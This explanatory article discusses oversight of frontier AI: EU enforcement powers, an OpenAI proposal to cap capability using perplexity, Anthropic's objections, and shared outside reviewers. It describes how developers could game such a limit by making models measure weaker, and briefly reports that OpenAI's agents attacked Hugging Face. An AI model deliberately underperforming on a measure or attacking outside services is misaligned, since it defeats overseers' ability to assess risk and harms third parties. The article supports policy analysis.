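The EU has the strongest powers to check a company's rating. Developers that sign its code of practice promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. The developer makes that judgement first, but the Commission can demand information and test the model, or appoint independent experts to test it. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict or withdraw the model.

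Of the three regimes, only the EU's lets an authority keep a model off the market for safety reasons, and even there the developer doesn't need permission to launch. The power also applies only within the EU. A developer could release a model elsewhere first, or use it internally for months, while the Commission was still gathering evidence.

### A scale for all companies

None of these laws makes companies' ratings comparable. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026).

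Their suggested yardstick, which came from their colleague Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity. It measures how well a model predicts text. The tester shows the model a passage and records the probability it gave to each word (strictly, each token) that actually came next. If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + … + ln pₙ) / n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as though it were always choosing among four equally likely words. If it improves to one in two, its perplexity falls to 2.

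Perplexity has advantages as a common measure. Every company could calculate it on the same text in an afternoon, without biologists or a panel of judges. It also changes smoothly, so it doesn't saturate the way an exam does.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that it is easy to game, and that a limit based on it would push developers towards more reinforcement learning.

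The first objection is strong because perplexity mainly reflects pretraining. Later training and better tools can enable a model to write exploits or work for days without making it any better at predicting a newspaper article. Human performance also provides no natural threshold on this measure. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were already worse at the task than fairly small models that nobody considered dangerous.

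A developer facing a limit would want its model to look weaker, which is the reverse of how tests are usually gamed. This isn't hard to do, because turning a model into a chatbot often makes it worse at predicting ordinary text while making it more useful. An agreement would therefore have to specify the stage of training at which to measure the model, and keep the test passages secret.

The third objection raises a safety problem. A limit on perplexity alone could lead developers who can't make a model better at prediction to put more computing power into reinforcement learning, the stage of training that has recently caused the most trouble. OpenAI paused this stage after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

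Other common scales have similar problems. The laws go by the computing power used in training, which is easy to define but doesn't account for better algorithms. An index of many benchmarks captures more, but METR's estimates for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how it analysed such an index. Two models with the same general ability could also differ widely in how well they hack or design proteins. Every developer could use a shared scale to decide when to run its most demanding tests, but would still need thresholds for particular harms.

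Anthropic's policy suggests relying on shared outside reviewers instead of a shared scale. The reviewers would decide which developers have to make a case for their models' safety and whether each case is good enough, and countries would try to agree on standards of evidence. This would suit dangers that can't be measured with a single number. The reviewers would need the authority to reject a developer's case and, at every leading developer, the kind of access METR had in the autumn of 2026.
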